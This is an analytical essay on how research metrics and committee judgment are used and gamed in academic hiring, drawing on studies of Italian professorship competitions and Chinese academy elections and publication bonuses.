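Self-citation is harder to judge, because citing one's own earlier work is often appropriate. Ioannidis and Maniadis suggest looking for people whose share of self-citations is extreme for their field. Among top-cited authors in economics and business, 5% have a share above 16.6%, while in physics and astronomy 5% have a share above 40.6%. Both figures count citations by coauthors of the cited paper as self-citations.

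Publishing such a cut-off shows people how much they can cite themselves without being flagged. An economist with 1,000 citations, of which 50 are self-citations, could add another 138 self-citations and remain just under 16.6%. That would raise the total by 14%, and nobody looking only for outliers would notice. But without the check there would be no limit. This kind of detection seems to stop the worst behavior while permitting much of the rest.

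Ioannidis and Maniadis think the most common trick is gift authorship, the practice of listing as an author someone (often the head of a department) who did not do enough to deserve it. It may also be the hardest to catch, since a boss who receives five gift authorships a year will look like a productive scientist, though one who receives 70 will stand out. Many journals now ask authors to state what each of them contributed, but according to the companion article, authors can game these statements too, and there is hardly any way to verify them.

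Even an extreme value needs interpretation. Very high output can come from a dedicated scientist, a recipient of gift authorships or a fraud, and Ioannidis and Maniadis warn against condemning people on one number. Somebody has to examine the case, and in a corrupt university that may be the same boss. Public data at least lets someone outside the university raise the alarm.

### Corrected metrics and incomplete databases

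Denissen, Sijtsma and van der Aalst (2026), in *Towards a more informed and balanced use of scientific performance metrics*, also defend metrics, but they are less confident that better formulas can stay ahead of gaming. They cite a 2021 study by Koltun and Hafner, which found that the h-index stopped tracking scientific reputation soon after Hirsch introduced it. They mainly blame the growing number of authors per paper. Some of that growth is surely honest, because many projects now need large teams, but all of it makes the index less informative.

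Ioannidis and other researchers have built a composite score, the c-index, to correct for this. Four of its six parts adjust for the number of coauthors or count only papers on which the scientist was the sole, first or last author. Denissen and colleagues note that a critic who took Campbell's law seriously would expect people to eventually corrupt the new score too. If universities adopted it, a department head who now settles for a place in the middle of the author list would have a reason to demand the last place.

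They propose looking at the numbers first and then having people interpret them. A reader of the file might learn, for instance, that a candidate's best work depended on a supervisor who won't be moving with them. This review reduces the savings that make central metrics attractive to poor universities.

A central metric also has the same gaps as its database. Denissen and colleagues report a comparison of Web of Science, Scopus and Google Scholar, the three main sources of citation counts, on 2,299 highly cited papers. Only 46.9% of the citations appeared in all three databases, and another 36.9% appeared only in Google Scholar. A computer scientist often has almost four times as many citations in Google Scholar as in Web of Science, which covers few conferences. Google Scholar's higher totals aren't necessarily more accurate, because it sometimes counts the same citation twice.

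Ioannidis and Maniadis admit that leaving out journals from the Global South further disadvantages researchers there, and reply that databases can include more of these journals. That would help honest researchers whose readers publish in them. But Ioannidis and Maniadis also note that fake papers and citation rings mostly operate through journals with little influence on science. A database that adds more small journals will also count more citations from fake papers and rings, unless somebody decides which small journals deserve to be included.

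## Italian professorships: local committees, national thresholds and back

Ioannidis and Maniadis expect metrics to help most where decision-makers are corrupt. Italy is a good place to check this, because its governments have repeatedly changed who chooses professors and how much the choice depends on metrics. Most changes were at least partly a response to favoritism under the previous rules.

| Year | Level of the competition | Who chooses the committee | National minimum scores |
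|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1998 | National | Professors in the field, partly by lot | No |
| 1998 | Each university | The university appoints one member, professors in the field elect four | No |
| 2008 | Each university | The university appoints one, the ministry draws four from twelve whom professors elect | No |
| 2012 | National qualification, then each university | The ministry draws five for the national stage | Yes |
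| 2026 | Each university | The university appoints one, a draw from national lists picks the rest | Yes, self-declared |

### Local hiring and shared surnames

Until 1998, each field held a national competition every few years. A committee picked about 20% more winners than there were vacancies, and universities hired from the list. *Academic Dynasties* (Durante, Labartino and Perotti, 2011) describes how committee members traded votes, each supporting another's protégé in return for the same favor. This did limited damage because winners usually outnumbered committee members. If a committee of nine had to name 30 winners, each member could choose one protégé and 21 places would remain, which by some accounts the members filled largely on merit.

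The 1998 reform let each university run its own competition. The university appointed one of the five committee members, and professors of the discipline across the country elected the other four. The committee named three winners (later two, then one), whom any university with a vacancy could hire. Committee members now outnumbered winners, so candidates without a patron had little chance. Professors still traded favors, but one who helped another university's preferred candidate had to wait for the return favor until their own university opened a post.

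An earlier count by Perotti, covering 40 of these competitions for full professorships in economics, suggests how local they were. Insiders, who already worked at the university holding the competition, had a 44% chance of getting the job there, compared with 5% for outsiders. Some of this gap may be innocent, since a university with a strong internal candidate had more reason to hold a competition.

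A department faced no penalty for hiring badly, because professors' salaries depended on rank and seniority, and the government funded universities according to their past spending.

Relatives often share a surname, so Durante and colleagues used shared surnames to measure favoritism toward relatives. Using the names of Italian professors from 1988 to 2008, they calculated the percentage of each department's members who shared a surname with at least one other member. They defined a department as everyone at a university in the same broad discipline. Some professors share a surname by coincidence, especially in regions where a few names are common. To allow for this, the economists drew 5,000 random groups of the same size as the department from the region's tax records and subtracted the percentage in the median group.

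Their second index is the chance that two randomly chosen members share a surname, with the same correction. A department of six people might consist of three pairs of namesakes, or all six might share one surname. Every member has a namesake in both cases, but the chance that two randomly chosen members share a surname is 20% in the first and 100% in the second.

Durante and colleagues expected local control to do more harm in places with little civic capital, roughly the habit of following public affairs and respecting common rules. They measured this mainly by how many people in the province read non-sports newspapers. Where people read the news, a rector (the head of a university) who hires a daughter is more likely to be found out and to feel ashamed. Exposure was one of the few deterrents, since hiring her cost the university no money.

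After the reform, the percentage of professors with a namesake in their department rose by 0.65 percentage points more in provinces with low readership than in those with high readership, a sizable difference given that the average over the whole period was 3.7%. The second index rose by about 20% in the low-readership provinces, while in the others it fell by about 10% and later recovered.

The result for the second index depends on leaving out one tiny department. Agricultural and veterinary sciences at Trieste had about three professors until it hired one with a colleague's surname. This raised the chance of picking two namesakes from 0 to 16.7%, compared with 0.045% in the average department. When this department is included, the estimated effect turns negative and is no longer statistically significant. The result for the simple percentage doesn't depend on Trieste, so it deserves more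 weight. But the evidence for it is weaker when civic capital is measured by blood donations instead of newspaper readership, because the increase may then continue an earlier trend.

Counting shared surnames also misses many wives, sons-in-law and friends. During one rector's term, the University of Bari hired or promoted two of his sons, his daughter, his wife and his son-in-law, all in his own department of economics. Durante and colleagues found documented cases from 2000 to 2010 at 18 of the 57 universities they studied, counting only close relatives of a rector or faculty head.

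The increase in shared surnames was almost the same in mathematics, the natural sciences and engineering as in medicine, law and the humanities. Publication records are usually easier to compare in the first group, but this doesn't seem to have restrained the committees. That is some evidence that making metrics available is not enough to restrain a corrupt committee.

Departments with more shared surnames also did worse in a national assessment of research from 2001 to 2003, although whatever encourages nepotism may harm research in other ways too. Damage to Italian science as a whole is harder to find. *Does random selection of commissioners improve the quality of selected candidates?* (Checchi, De Poli and Rettore, 2017) cites an earlier study by Checchi and others that found no significant effect of the 1998 reform on Italian academics' papers or citations.

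### Drawing evaluators by lot

In 2008 the government tried to stop the vote trading but left the competitions with the universities. Professors in each field now elected twelve potential committee members, and the ministry drew four of them at random. The university still appointed the fifth member.

This made deals much less reliable. Under the 1998 rules, a university's own member needed two allies among the four elected members to have a majority. Under the new rules, a professor with four allies among the twelve had only a 41% chance that at least two of them would be drawn.

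Checchi and colleagues compared 664 competitions held before and after the change at four large universities in Padua, Milan, Naples and Rome. They counted a candidate as connected to a committee member if both worked at the same university. These connections helped candidates less after the change. But insiders kept their advantage, and candidates' scientific standing, measured by the h-index, did not become significantly more important. It mattered only for full professorships in fields that routinely use citation data, and even there its effect was very small.

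The insiders' advantage may have survived the draw because the university still had its own member on the committee, and the committee could still name two winners, so it could give one place to the local candidate and the other to somebody else. Checchi and colleagues also point out that drawing members by lot doesn't make them better at judging research.

The winners had higher h-indices after the change, but the committees' choices may not be the reason, because candidates also behaved differently. They applied to more competitions, then withdrew from some once they knew who would be judging, partly because the rules allowed only five applications a year. The four universities account for 11% of the competitions in Italy in those years, so the pattern elsewhere could be different.

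### A threshold followed by a committee

Two years later, parliament added a national stage before the local competitions. From 2012, anyone who wanted to become an associate or full professor at a public university first had to obtain the national scientific qualification (ASN, from its Italian initials). Universities then held their own competitions among those who qualified. According to Makany and Zinovyeva (2026), in *Top Researchers on Scientific Committees*, the aim was to make standards more uniform and limit local favoritism.

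The ASN combined a formula with judgment. ANVUR, a new national evaluation agency, used three indicators. In the sciences and engineering, these were the number of journal articles, the number of citations and the h-index. In the humanities and social sciences, they were the numbers of publications, books and articles in journals on an approved list. ANVUR originally set each threshold at the median for professors who already held the rank (Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich, 2019, *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation*). A candidate for full professor had to do better than half of the existing full professors on two of the three indicators.

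Two of the three science indicators depended on citations, and the ASN counted self-citations. Suppose the medians in the chemist's field were 12 articles, 60 citations and an h-index of 4. With six articles, 59 citations and an h-index of 4, she would exceed none of them. If her next paper cited two of her old ones, including the fifth most-cited, she would have 61 citations and an h-index of 5. She would then pass with only seven articles, five below the median.

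ANVUR recalculated the thresholds for each round. If everyone in the field, professors included, added ten self-citations, the median would rise by ten and nobody would gain. An honest candidate who added none while the others did would be ten citations further from passing. Professors also had a reason to add self-citations, because they had to meet their own thresholds to sit on the committees.

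Candidates who passed the thresholds still needed the votes of at least four of the five committee members. The ministry drew the members at random from eligible volunteers, with no more than one from any university. Each committee chose its criteria before opening the applications, then read each candidate's CV and up to ten publications. It could reject candidates with excellent metrics. In the first round it could also accept candidates with poor ones, though accounts differ on how freely. Baccini and colleagues describe exceptions in specific circumstances, while Makany and Zinovyeva describe the indicators as recommendations that became formal minimums in later rounds.

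This system was harder to corrupt than a local competition because a patron needed four votes out of five from people chosen by lot, and the ministry published every vote and report online. But the four-vote rule made it easier to block a good candidate, which took only two votes. The ASN was also only a license to compete, so a university could still prefer its own candidate over a better one if both had the license.

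### Citations from home

Some scientists responded to the thresholds by citing themselves more. Baccini and colleagues cite a study of four research areas by Seeber and others, which found that scientists who needed the qualification significantly increased their self-citations after 2010. Another study, by Scarpa and others, found an anomalous peak in engineers' self-citation rates in 2013, the year of the second round.

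Researchers can also agree to cite each other. If ten chemists who have never worked together each cite the other nine, their self-citations don't increase, so a check on individual self-citations won't detect the arrangement. Baccini and colleagues reasoned that widespread gaming of either kind would still show up in national totals, because most of the extra citations would come from other Italian papers.

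They therefore defined a country's inwardness as

inwardness = 100 × (country self-citations) / (all citations to the country's papers)

A citation is a country self-citation if the citing and cited papers share at least one country. The measure requires no judgment about which citations are honest, but it is sensitive to international collaboration. If an Italian and a French chemist write a paper together and a French colleague cites it, the citation counts as a self-citation for both Italy and France. More collaboration therefore tends to raise inwardness even when nobody is gaming citations.

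Baccini and colleagues compared Italy with the other countries of the G10, a group of rich countries that includes France, Germany and Japan, from 2000 to 2016. Italy's inwardness broke from its earlier trend in the years after the 2010 reform and ended up the highest in the group, overall and in a large majority of research fields. Italy also had the lowest rate of international collaboration, so collaboration probably doesn't explain its high inwardness.

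They conclude that the most likely explanation is strategic citing across Italian science, through self-citations, citation clubs or both. The timing of the change fits, and so does its breadth, because the thresholds applied in every scientific field. Scientists also had incentives outside the ASN, since local hiring committees had to take citation metrics into account and the agency's national research assessments relied heavily on them.

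It is much less certain how much of the increase was deliberate. Suppose a country's papers receive 100 citations, 20 of them from home. Its inwardness would rise from 20 to 30 if its own researchers added about 14 citations, or if foreigners supplied only 47 instead of 80. The ratio alone doesn't show which happened. An intermediate possibility is that Italians responded to the article threshold by publishing more papers, which would produce more citations from Italy even if citing habits stayed the same.

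The study by Seeber and others is better evidence of intent because it singles out the scientists who stood to gain, but it covers only four areas and can't detect citation clubs. Inwardness can reveal a change across a whole country, but it gives no grounds for accusing any particular scientist, who may have had good reasons for every citation.

### Connections after a random draw

The ASN also produced unusually good evidence on favoritism. Candidates in the first round had to register before they knew who would judge them. The ministry then drew the committees at random from a pool of professors. Some candidates ended up with a colleague, a coauthor or their doctoral supervisor on their committee, while others had similar ties only to professors who were not drawn. Because chance separated the two groups, differences in how they fared are probably due to the connection.

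Bagues, Sylos-Labini and Zinovyeva (2019), in *Connections in Scientific Committees and Applicants' Self-Selection*, followed about 69,000 applications. Candidates withdrew about 10,000 after the draw, and the committees evaluated the other 59,000. Across all applications, including the withdrawn ones, a connection to a committee member raised the success rate by 4.5 percentage points (13%), from roughly 35% to 39%. Within the same committee, connected candidates also got better assessments from the person they knew than from the other members.

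Candidates with a connection on the committee were three percentage points more likely to withdraw their application. Those who withdrew mostly had weak research records. Rejected candidates had to wait two years before applying again, so it helped to know in advance that an application would fail. Presumably the connection could tell them, or they could guess from knowing that person's standards. They don't seem to have withdrawn for fear of a hostile evaluator, since many came back a year later, before the same committee, and did better than other returning candidates.

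Because the weakest of the candidates with connections had left, the connected candidates who remained were better than average. A researcher who looked only at the evaluated applications would overestimate the connection premium by 29%, even after controlling for many achievements. Bagues and colleagues warn that similar estimates, including one for elections to the Chinese academies, may have the same problem.

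The premium may partly reflect better information rather than friendship. The paper has a simple model of this, which can be illustrated with an example. Suppose 30% of candidates are good. Half of the evaluators pass everyone, and the other half are strict and pass only candidates they believe to be good. All evaluators are honest, but strict ones can recognize a good candidate only among people they know, and they reject strangers because most candidates are not good. Strangers then pass 50% of the time, when they get a lenient evaluator. Connected candidates pass 65% of the time, because strict evaluators also pass the 30% of them who are good. This produces a connection premium of 15 points without any favoritism.

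Now suppose that evaluators can see everyone's quality but always pass their friends. Connected candidates pass 100% of the time and strangers 65%. The two cases differ in the quality of the successful candidates. If the premium comes from information, 46% of the successful connected candidates are good, compared with 30% of the successful strangers. If it comes from favoritism, the percentages are reversed.

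Looking at how winners perform later can help show whether evaluators favor connected candidates out of bias or because they have better information about them. Zinovyeva and Bagues did this for Spain, where strongly connected candidates were 50% more likely to win promotion. According to Checchi and colleagues, they concluded from the winners' output over the next five years that both played a role, but that bias explained more of the advantage.

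For Italy, Bagues and colleagues leave both explanations open, but they report that the premium was similar for candidates with strong and weak research records. Information alone is hard to square with this, because it should help candidates who are better than they look on paper but also expose some who are worse. If strict evaluators passed candidates with strong records by default, knowing those candidates would lead them to vote against some. Favoritism therefore probably accounts for at least part of the 4.5 points.

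When committees are drawn at random, luck decides whether a candidate has a connection on the committee, but in a small field this remains common. The average pool of potential evaluators had 26 members. A candidate with one friend in the pool would have a 19% chance of that friend being drawn for a committee of five. With three friends, at three different universities, the chance of at least one being drawn would be about 49%. Well-connected candidates therefore keep an advantage under a lottery, although none is guaranteed a friend on the committee.

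### What good evaluators add and what they cost

Italy could have kept the thresholds and dropped the committees if committees added only favoritism to the numbers. Makany and Zinovyeva again used the random selection of evaluators, this time to test whether the evaluators' own ability made a difference. They compared committees that by chance got stronger or weaker members, as measured by the number of articles each member had published in high-impact journals over the previous ten years.

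Better-published evaluators were stricter. Replacing an average evaluator with one whose publication record was one standard deviation stronger lowered a candidate's chance of qualifying by 1.5 percentage points, from a base of 37%. Better-published evaluators also gave less weight to how much a candidate had published and more to where the work had appeared.

Makany and Zinovyeva found that candidates passed by stronger committees went on to receive more citations than those passed by weaker committees, while the candidates they rejected received fewer. Strictness alone would not produce this improvement. A committee that only raises the bar passes better people on average but also rejects better people, because those who used to narrowly pass now fail. New associate professors from stronger committees were also more likely to become full professors within ten years, by about one percentage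 point on a base of 17%. The differences persisted after the economists controlled for the candidates' past productivity, so the evaluators apparently noticed something that wasn't in the record.

The evidence has a weakness, because it judges evaluators by the metrics and later promotions of the candidates they select. Evaluators who publish in prestigious journals may prefer candidates who will do the same, and such candidates will get more citations whether or not their work is better. Later promotions also depend on other committees with similar preferences.

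Strong evaluators also seem to have improved their colleagues' evaluations. Members who happened to serve with better-published professors became stricter and wrote longer, more complex reports. Publishing the reports may have encouraged this, since members would not want to look careless next to a distinguished colleague.

The work is heavy and essentially unpaid. A typical member spent 200 to 300 hours over two years, according to informal conversations with evaluators, and a committee judged about 270 candidates on average. That is roughly 45 to 65 minutes per candidate, including meetings and report writing, for a file that could contain ten publications. Members can't have read most of them closely. They probably relied on journal names and citation counts, in which case some of what looks like judgment was a second use of the metrics.

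Even so, serving reduced evaluators' total publications by about a fifth of a typical year's output, and they later supervised fewer doctoral students. The loss was larger for the most productive researchers, who were also the most valuable as evaluators. These researchers also became especially reluctant to volunteer again after serving once. The share of eligible professors who volunteered fell from about half in 2012 to roughly 35% in 2021. Wearing out good evaluators can therefore damage a system of judgment, as favoritism can.

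### Law 129 and the return to local committees

In July 2026 the Italian parliament voted to abolish the ASN. The official reason, given in a document from the Parlamento italiano, was that the test no longer served its original purpose of certifying a minimum level of qualification and productivity. The business newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore reported in *Universities* that the six rounds since 2012 had qualified more than 71,000 people, of whom universities had hired fewer than 40,000. Candidates had also filed more than 2,500 court appeals over the ASN between 2013 and 2024, compared with 45 over the appointment of professors. But the ASN judged many people and published its reasons, which gave rejected candidates both a motive and material for an appeal.

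Law 129 keeps a national formula but removes the national committee that used to read candidates' work. Under *Legge 16 luglio 2026, n. 129* (Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2026), the ministry will set minimum requirements for each field and rank, on a proposal from ANVUR. These must take account of teaching, research grants, and the quantity and continuity of a candidate's publications. Candidates will declare online that they meet the requirements, and the hiring committee will check.

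Each university will then run its own competition. For a professorship, the university appoints one member of the committee, and the other four are drawn by lot from national lists of volunteers at other universities. In fields with fewer than 40 professors available, the committee has three members, two of them drawn by lot. The committee considers 10 to 15 publications by each candidate, discusses them with the candidate and observes the candidate teaching. It then names the most deserving candidate. The department still proposes the hire.

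Critics think this invites nepotism. Before the vote, humanities members of the National University Council wrote to the minister, Anna Maria Bernini. They called the combination of quantitative criteria and purely local competitions "a return to the past", as Il Sole 24 Ore reported in *Farewell to Asn worries academia*. The opposition Democratic Party voted against the law, and its research office, the Ufficio Documentazione e Studi, accuses it of favoring opaque practices in *DDL Università* (2026). Bernini denied any risk of nepotism. Associations of scholars in business, law and the social sciences thought it reasonable to drop the ASN, provided academics had a say in the requirements.

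The nearest precedent partly supports the critics. The committees of 2008 also had one internal member and four chosen by lot, and insiders did as well as before. Under the new rules, however, the committee names only one candidate, so it can't give one place to the department's favourite and another to the strongest candidate. Universities must also reserve a quarter of their professorships for outsiders, up from a fifth.

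The most important difference may be that ANVUR will assess the people universities hire three years after they start work, and the results will affect how much public funding each university receives. In 1998 a department could appoint a member's relative without losing funding, and the new rule is meant to change that. Ciavarella and Cacucciolo (2026), in *Reclutamento universitario*, support the direction of the reform but think this part is too weak, because such assessments now carry little weight in funding. They want a guaranteed minimum weight, and they want ANVUR to examine how a university chose its candidates as well as what the winners published. Otherwise the penalty for favoritism may depend on a publication count, which a favored candidate would have three years to inflate.

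The job advertisement is another weak point. Law 129 lets a university specify particular research topics, as long as they belong to the field and fit its strategic plan. A department can now ask for a specialist it needs, such as a historian of medieval trade, but it can also tailor the topics to a candidate it already favors. Even an impartial committee would then have few other candidates to choose from.

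To help with such problems, the ministry signed a two-year agreement with the national anti-corruption authority, ANAC, on 30 July 2026, according to il Giornale's *Università, MUR-ANAC firmano protocollo per trasparenza nei concorsi e reclutamento* (2026). It covers the principles behind the minimum requirements, the lists of evaluators, the grounds for excluding them and the random draws. ANAC's president, Giuseppe Busia, listed "tailor-made calls" among the practices to overcome, as Il Sole 24 Ore reported in *Transparency in new university recruitment processes*. But the agreement concerns guidelines and prevention plans, so it will presumably do little about a particular committee that has already decided on a candidate.

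The draws will also need many evaluators. In most fields, the law excludes anyone who served on a hiring committee in that field during the previous year, so a field with 40 volunteers could fill the external seats for only about ten competitions a year. The law provides no new public money, and the best researchers were already volunteering less under the ASN.

Antoniotti (2026), in *Concorsi universitari*, argues that neither the new law nor the opposition's plan for a national competition will end localism. He proposes separating recruitment from promotion, which Italian competitions now combine. A university would recruit only outsiders and promote its existing staff through a different procedure. Local candidates would then no longer compete against outsiders, which is when a committee has the most reason to cheat, but two universities could still hire each other's protégés.

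Much of the reform depends on ministerial decrees that will set the requirements and the procedure for the draws. The law allowed 60 days for some decrees and 90 for others. On 4 November 2026, Ciavarella and Cacucciolo wrote that the decrees were late. The old rules, including the ASN, remain in force until the ministry has set both the requirements and the procedure.

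## China: elections to the academies and payments for papers

China used formulas and judgment for different rewards, whereas Italy combined thresholds and committees in a single procedure. The members of China's two national academies elect new members after discussing the candidates in a closed meeting. From the 1990s, many Chinese universities paid scientists a set sum for each paper they published in an indexed journal.

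### How the academies elect members

The Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS) and the Chinese Academy of Engineering (CAE) hold elections every two years, and most candidates fail. The CAS had 639 candidates in 2025, according to its *China Announces Qualified Candidate List for 2025 Academician Selection* (2025). It elected 73 new members that November.

The best evidence on these elections is *Social Ties and Favoritism in Chinese Science* (Fisman, Shi and colleagues, 2017), which the *Journal of Political Economy* published in 2018. It covers the seven rounds from 2001 to 2013, in which 14% of candidacies succeeded. Winning brought large rewards. In Hunan province, for example, a member's employer had to provide a salary of at least 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), a research budget of at least a million yuan, and a car with a driver. An ordinary full professor earned less than half that salary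 and got no car.

Each academy has departments for broad fields such as chemistry, and each department has a standing committee of 15 to 23 members that runs its elections. In the first stage, groups of specialists evaluate the candidates in writing, and then everyone in the department votes by mail. About 40% of candidates pass this stage.

In the second stage the department meets in person. Three members chosen by the standing committee report on each remaining candidate, and those present vote to produce a short list and then vote again. Ordinary members can skip the meeting, but standing committee members have to attend.

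### The hometown advantage

In China, people from the same hometown often do each other favors, a custom called *laoxiang guanxi*. Fisman and colleagues counted a candidate as connected if at least one member of the department's standing committee was born in the same city. About 10% of candidates were connected. The economists looked up birthplaces in official biographies, employers' websites and the online encyclopedia Baike, and left out 766 candidates whose birthplace they couldn't find.

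| | Connected | Not connected |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the first stage | 38.8% | 40.6% |
| Won, among those who passed | 49.4% | 32.2% |
| Won, among all candidates | 19.6% | 13.7% |
| Median h-index of all candidates | 4 | 4.5 |
| Median h-index of winners | 4.5 | 10 |

After controlling for age, publications, rank and other differences, Fisman and colleagues estimate that a hometown tie raised a candidate's chance of election by 5.3 percentage points, a 39% increase over the 13.7% chance of a candidate without one. Having a paper with at least 100 citations raised it only slightly more, by about 6 points.

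A hometown tie helped only if it was to someone with influence over that election. Sharing a hometown with an ordinary member of the department didn't help, nor did sharing one with a standing committee member in another department. This makes it unlikely that the advantage arose because some cities produce better chemists.

All of the advantage came from the second stage, where a tie added about 16 points. Publications mattered much more in the first stage, when a highly cited paper raised the chance of getting through by 13 points. The data can't show why ties mattered only in the second stage. The face-to-face meeting may be the reason, because people find it harder to vote against a colleague's friend when the colleague is in the room. But the standing committee also picks the three people who report on each candidate in that stage, and the obviously weak candidates have already gone,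 which leaves more room for a favor to decide the result.

### Self-selection

Bagues and colleagues showed that withdrawals inflated the connection premium in Italy, and they suspected the same problem in China. Candidates for the academies need a nomination, and the data don't include anyone whom a friend on the committee talked out of seeking one.

Fisman and colleagues can partly answer this, because they found that connected and unconnected candidates had similar publication records and did about equally well in the first stage. If the connected candidates had been better in some way that publications don't show, the specialists who evaluated them in writing should have noticed at least some of the difference.

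The economists also looked at cities that gained or lost a seat on a standing committee. When a city gained a seat, its candidates' success rate rose from 14.7% to 21.3%, and when it lost one, the rate fell from 18.3% to 12.8%. Permanent differences between cities can't explain these changes, but self-selection could, because a new committee member may also change who from that city seeks a nomination.

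Fisman and colleagues also compared the same person's chances in years with and without a tie, which is in principle a better test. The estimated advantage was about as large but no longer statistically significant. The test was weak because half of the candidates had been nominated only once and couldn't be included in the comparison.

If self-selection exaggerated the estimate by 29%, as it did in Italy, the true advantage would be about 30% instead of 39%. There is no reason to expect the same figure in China, so this is only a rough guide to how much self-selection might matter. It probably affects the size of the estimate more than the conclusion that ties helped. Still, nobody assigned the committee seats at random, so the Chinese evidence is weaker than the Italian on this point.

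### Who wins, and what follows them

The connected winners had weaker publication records. About 40% of the winners without a tie had a paper with at least 100 citations, and the share was roughly 20 points lower, or about half, among winners with a tie. Candidates with and without ties had started out with similar records, so the gap opened during the election, mostly in the second stage.

Fisman and colleagues conclude that favoritism explains the advantage of candidates from the same city as a committee member better than private knowledge of their work does. Such knowledge might matter because publications can be a poor guide to engineers. More than a third of the CAE's candidates had an h-index of zero, and some of them may have done excellent engineering. But a former classmate or a colleague should know at least as much about a candidate's work as someone from the same city, and the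 study found no consistent advantage from sharing a university or an employer with a committee member.

Bao and Huang (2024), in *Gender-specific favoritism in science*, also studied academy elections over about a decade. They found that some ties, such as a shared hometown, college or employer, can help men more than women with the same ties, and that women needed better scientific records to succeed. They attribute most of this gender gap to favoritism. An average over all candidates, like the one Fisman and colleagues report for college and employer ties, could therefore hide an advantage that went mainly to men.

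Hometown ties did limited damage overall, because fewer than one in seven new members had one. Fisman and colleagues calculate that removing these ties would have raised the share of new members with a highly cited paper by only 2.7 percentage points. Other kinds of favoritism would add to the damage, but the study can't measure them.

Each mistake could be expensive, though. Each additional academy member at a university was associated with an extra 63 million yuan (about $9.5 million) a year in government funding. The estimate compares each university with itself over time and adjusts for its number of researchers. Some of the extra funding may have come before the new member, since a university that is growing richer can afford to recruit academy members. Jinan University, for instance, advertised a salary of two million yuan and a free home. New members also became more than twice as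 likely to be appointed dean or president of a university, positions that gave them influence over other people's careers.

According to one newspaper account, a CAE member at Beijing Forestry University asked to retire, and the university refused because it would have lost funding and prestige.

### Changing the election rules

The hometown advantage almost disappeared in 2007, when the academies raised the share of votes a candidate needed from one half to two thirds and began publishing the candidates' names in two national newspapers.

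Suppose 90 members vote and 15 of them will support a friend whatever his record. Under the old rule he needed 45 votes, so he could win with 30 of the other 75, even though most of them opposed him. Under the new rule he needs 60 votes, so he must win over 45 of the other 75, a clear majority. Fisman and colleagues think the higher bar was important, but the publicity was introduced at the same time, and favors may have moved to ties they couldn't observe.

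The higher threshold may also have stopped a candidate from buying his way in. Zhang Shuguang, a senior engineer at the railway ministry, took about $7.5 million in bribes and used nearly half of it to try to buy membership of the CAS. He had never published a peer-reviewed article. In 2009, on his second attempt, he fell one vote short. If he was one vote short of two thirds, he would easily have met the old requirement.

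Scandals like this led to further changes. *排除干扰 回归学术 坚守本质* (Wu, 2014) reported that the president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences said in 2014 that non-academic factors were interfering with elections. According to *两院修章程立新规 让院士之“钢”用于创新之“刃”* (Sun, 2014), new charters took the right to recommend candidates away from ministries, local governments, research institutes and universities, and left it only with existing members and academic societies. The Chinese Academy of Sciences (2015) then barred civil servants and Communist Party officials from standing.

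These changes made it harder for a ministry to push its own official into the academy. But they may also have made connections to existing members more valuable, because there were fewer other ways to get nominated. The CAS also introduced a final vote by all members, which could have weakened the departments' cliques, but Fisman and colleagues report that people regarded it as largely a formality.

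Many later rules prohibit particular behavior. A July 2023 notice banned bribery and vote-buying, according to China Daily's *Guide released for selection of academicians* (2023). For the 2025 round, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' election website listed trial measures against lobbying for candidates, a code of conduct for candidates and a complaints procedure. Such rules can do little unless someone discovers and proves a favor, whereas the two-thirds requirement works even when favors go undetected.

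In 2025 the CAE also set aside eight extra places for engineers from private companies but filled only three, according to Xiong's *三名民企科学家当选院士说明什么* (2025). Xiong takes this as a sign that the academy kept its standards. Reserved places can correct a bias against outsiders, but they can also lower the standard for eligible candidates if an academy has to fill them.

### Cash for papers

In the 1990s Chinese universities began counting papers in journals covered by the Science Citation Index (SCI), which grew out of Garfield's 1963 index. Nanjing University did this first and later topped the national rankings, and other universities copied it. Administrators wanted China to publish more internationally. Many scientists also thought the count was fairer than peer review, which they considered biased by personal relationships and seniority. Like the American departments that Prendergast and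 Topel describe, they preferred a crude rule to judges they didn't trust.

Universities then paid researchers for publishing papers. *Publish or impoverish* (Quan, Chen and Shu, 2017) examined 168 policy documents from 100 Chinese universities and found payments from $30 to $165,000 for a single paper. The average payment for a paper in *Nature* or *Science* reached about $44,000 in 2016. Fisman and colleagues put an ordinary professor's salary at under $15,000 a year, so one such paper could earn roughly three years' pay.

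A payment rule like this takes the decision away from local colleagues. An editor in London who accepts a Chinese chemist's paper probably doesn't know which city she was born in and owes her dean no favors. In effect, the university was relying on the judgment of foreign journals. The rule's weakness is that an author who wanted easy money could look for the most careless journal on the list.

China's output of papers grew quickly and, by the US National Science Foundation's count, overtook that of the United States in 2016, with about 426,000 papers to 409,000. The bonuses can't explain all of this growth, because Chinese spending on research was rising by more than 20% a year, which would have produced many more papers anyway. Scientists also had reasons other than cash to publish. Zhang and Sivertsen, who study research policy, describe journal indicators as a "universal currency" for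 hiring, promotion, awards and funding, so a scientist who never received a bonus could still need papers to keep a job.

Fraud grew as well, including a trade in ready-made papers from companies known as paper mills. In Sami's *Behind China’s retractions, a paper-mill economy built on incentives*, Ivan Oransky, a co-founder of the website Retraction Watch, attributes the fraud to incentives, explaining that people whose whole careers depend on publication and citation counts will sometimes cheat. *Nature* reported in February 2024 that the publisher Hindawi had retracted more than 9,600 papers in 2023, about 8,200 of which had a coauthor in China.

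These figures show a serious problem, but not how much of it the bonuses caused. China publishes many papers, Hindawi's journals attracted a particularly large number of them, and promotion rules encouraged the same behavior as the bonuses. Retraction figures also leave out any cheating that nobody caught.

A bonus was much easier to obtain dishonestly than a seat in the academy. Zhang spent millions of dollars on one election and lost. A fake paper in an indexed journal could earn money at any university that based bonuses on the index, and also count towards promotion. But anyone can read a fake paper years later and report it, while votes in a closed meeting leave much less to examine.

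### The 2020 reform

In February 2020 the Ministry of Education and the Ministry of Science and Technology told universities and research institutes to stop relying on SCI paper counts and to stop paying bonuses for papers. Experts were to assess a small selection of each scientist's work instead. According to the LSE Impact Blog (2020), the number of publications and the journal impact factor would no longer count, and the policy encouraged publication in good Chinese journals.

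Padding a publication list is much less useful when evaluators ask for only a few selected works. A chemist who can submit only five papers gains little from writing a sixth, and splitting one result over three papers makes each of them less impressive. But the reform also returned power to the local experts whom many scientists had wanted to escape. If a panel lacks the time or knowledge to read five papers properly, it will probably look at which journals published them.

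The tools for doing that remained available for years. The library of the CAS had published a ranking of journals in four tiers since 2004, and it continued after the 2020 instructions. Xu (2026) explains in *China's Journal Reclassification Reform* that the library did not announce it would stop until 27 March 2026. Xu is a deputy director at the CAS's Research Evaluation Center and strongly supports the reform, but still calls the ranking the most influential evaluation benchmark in China.

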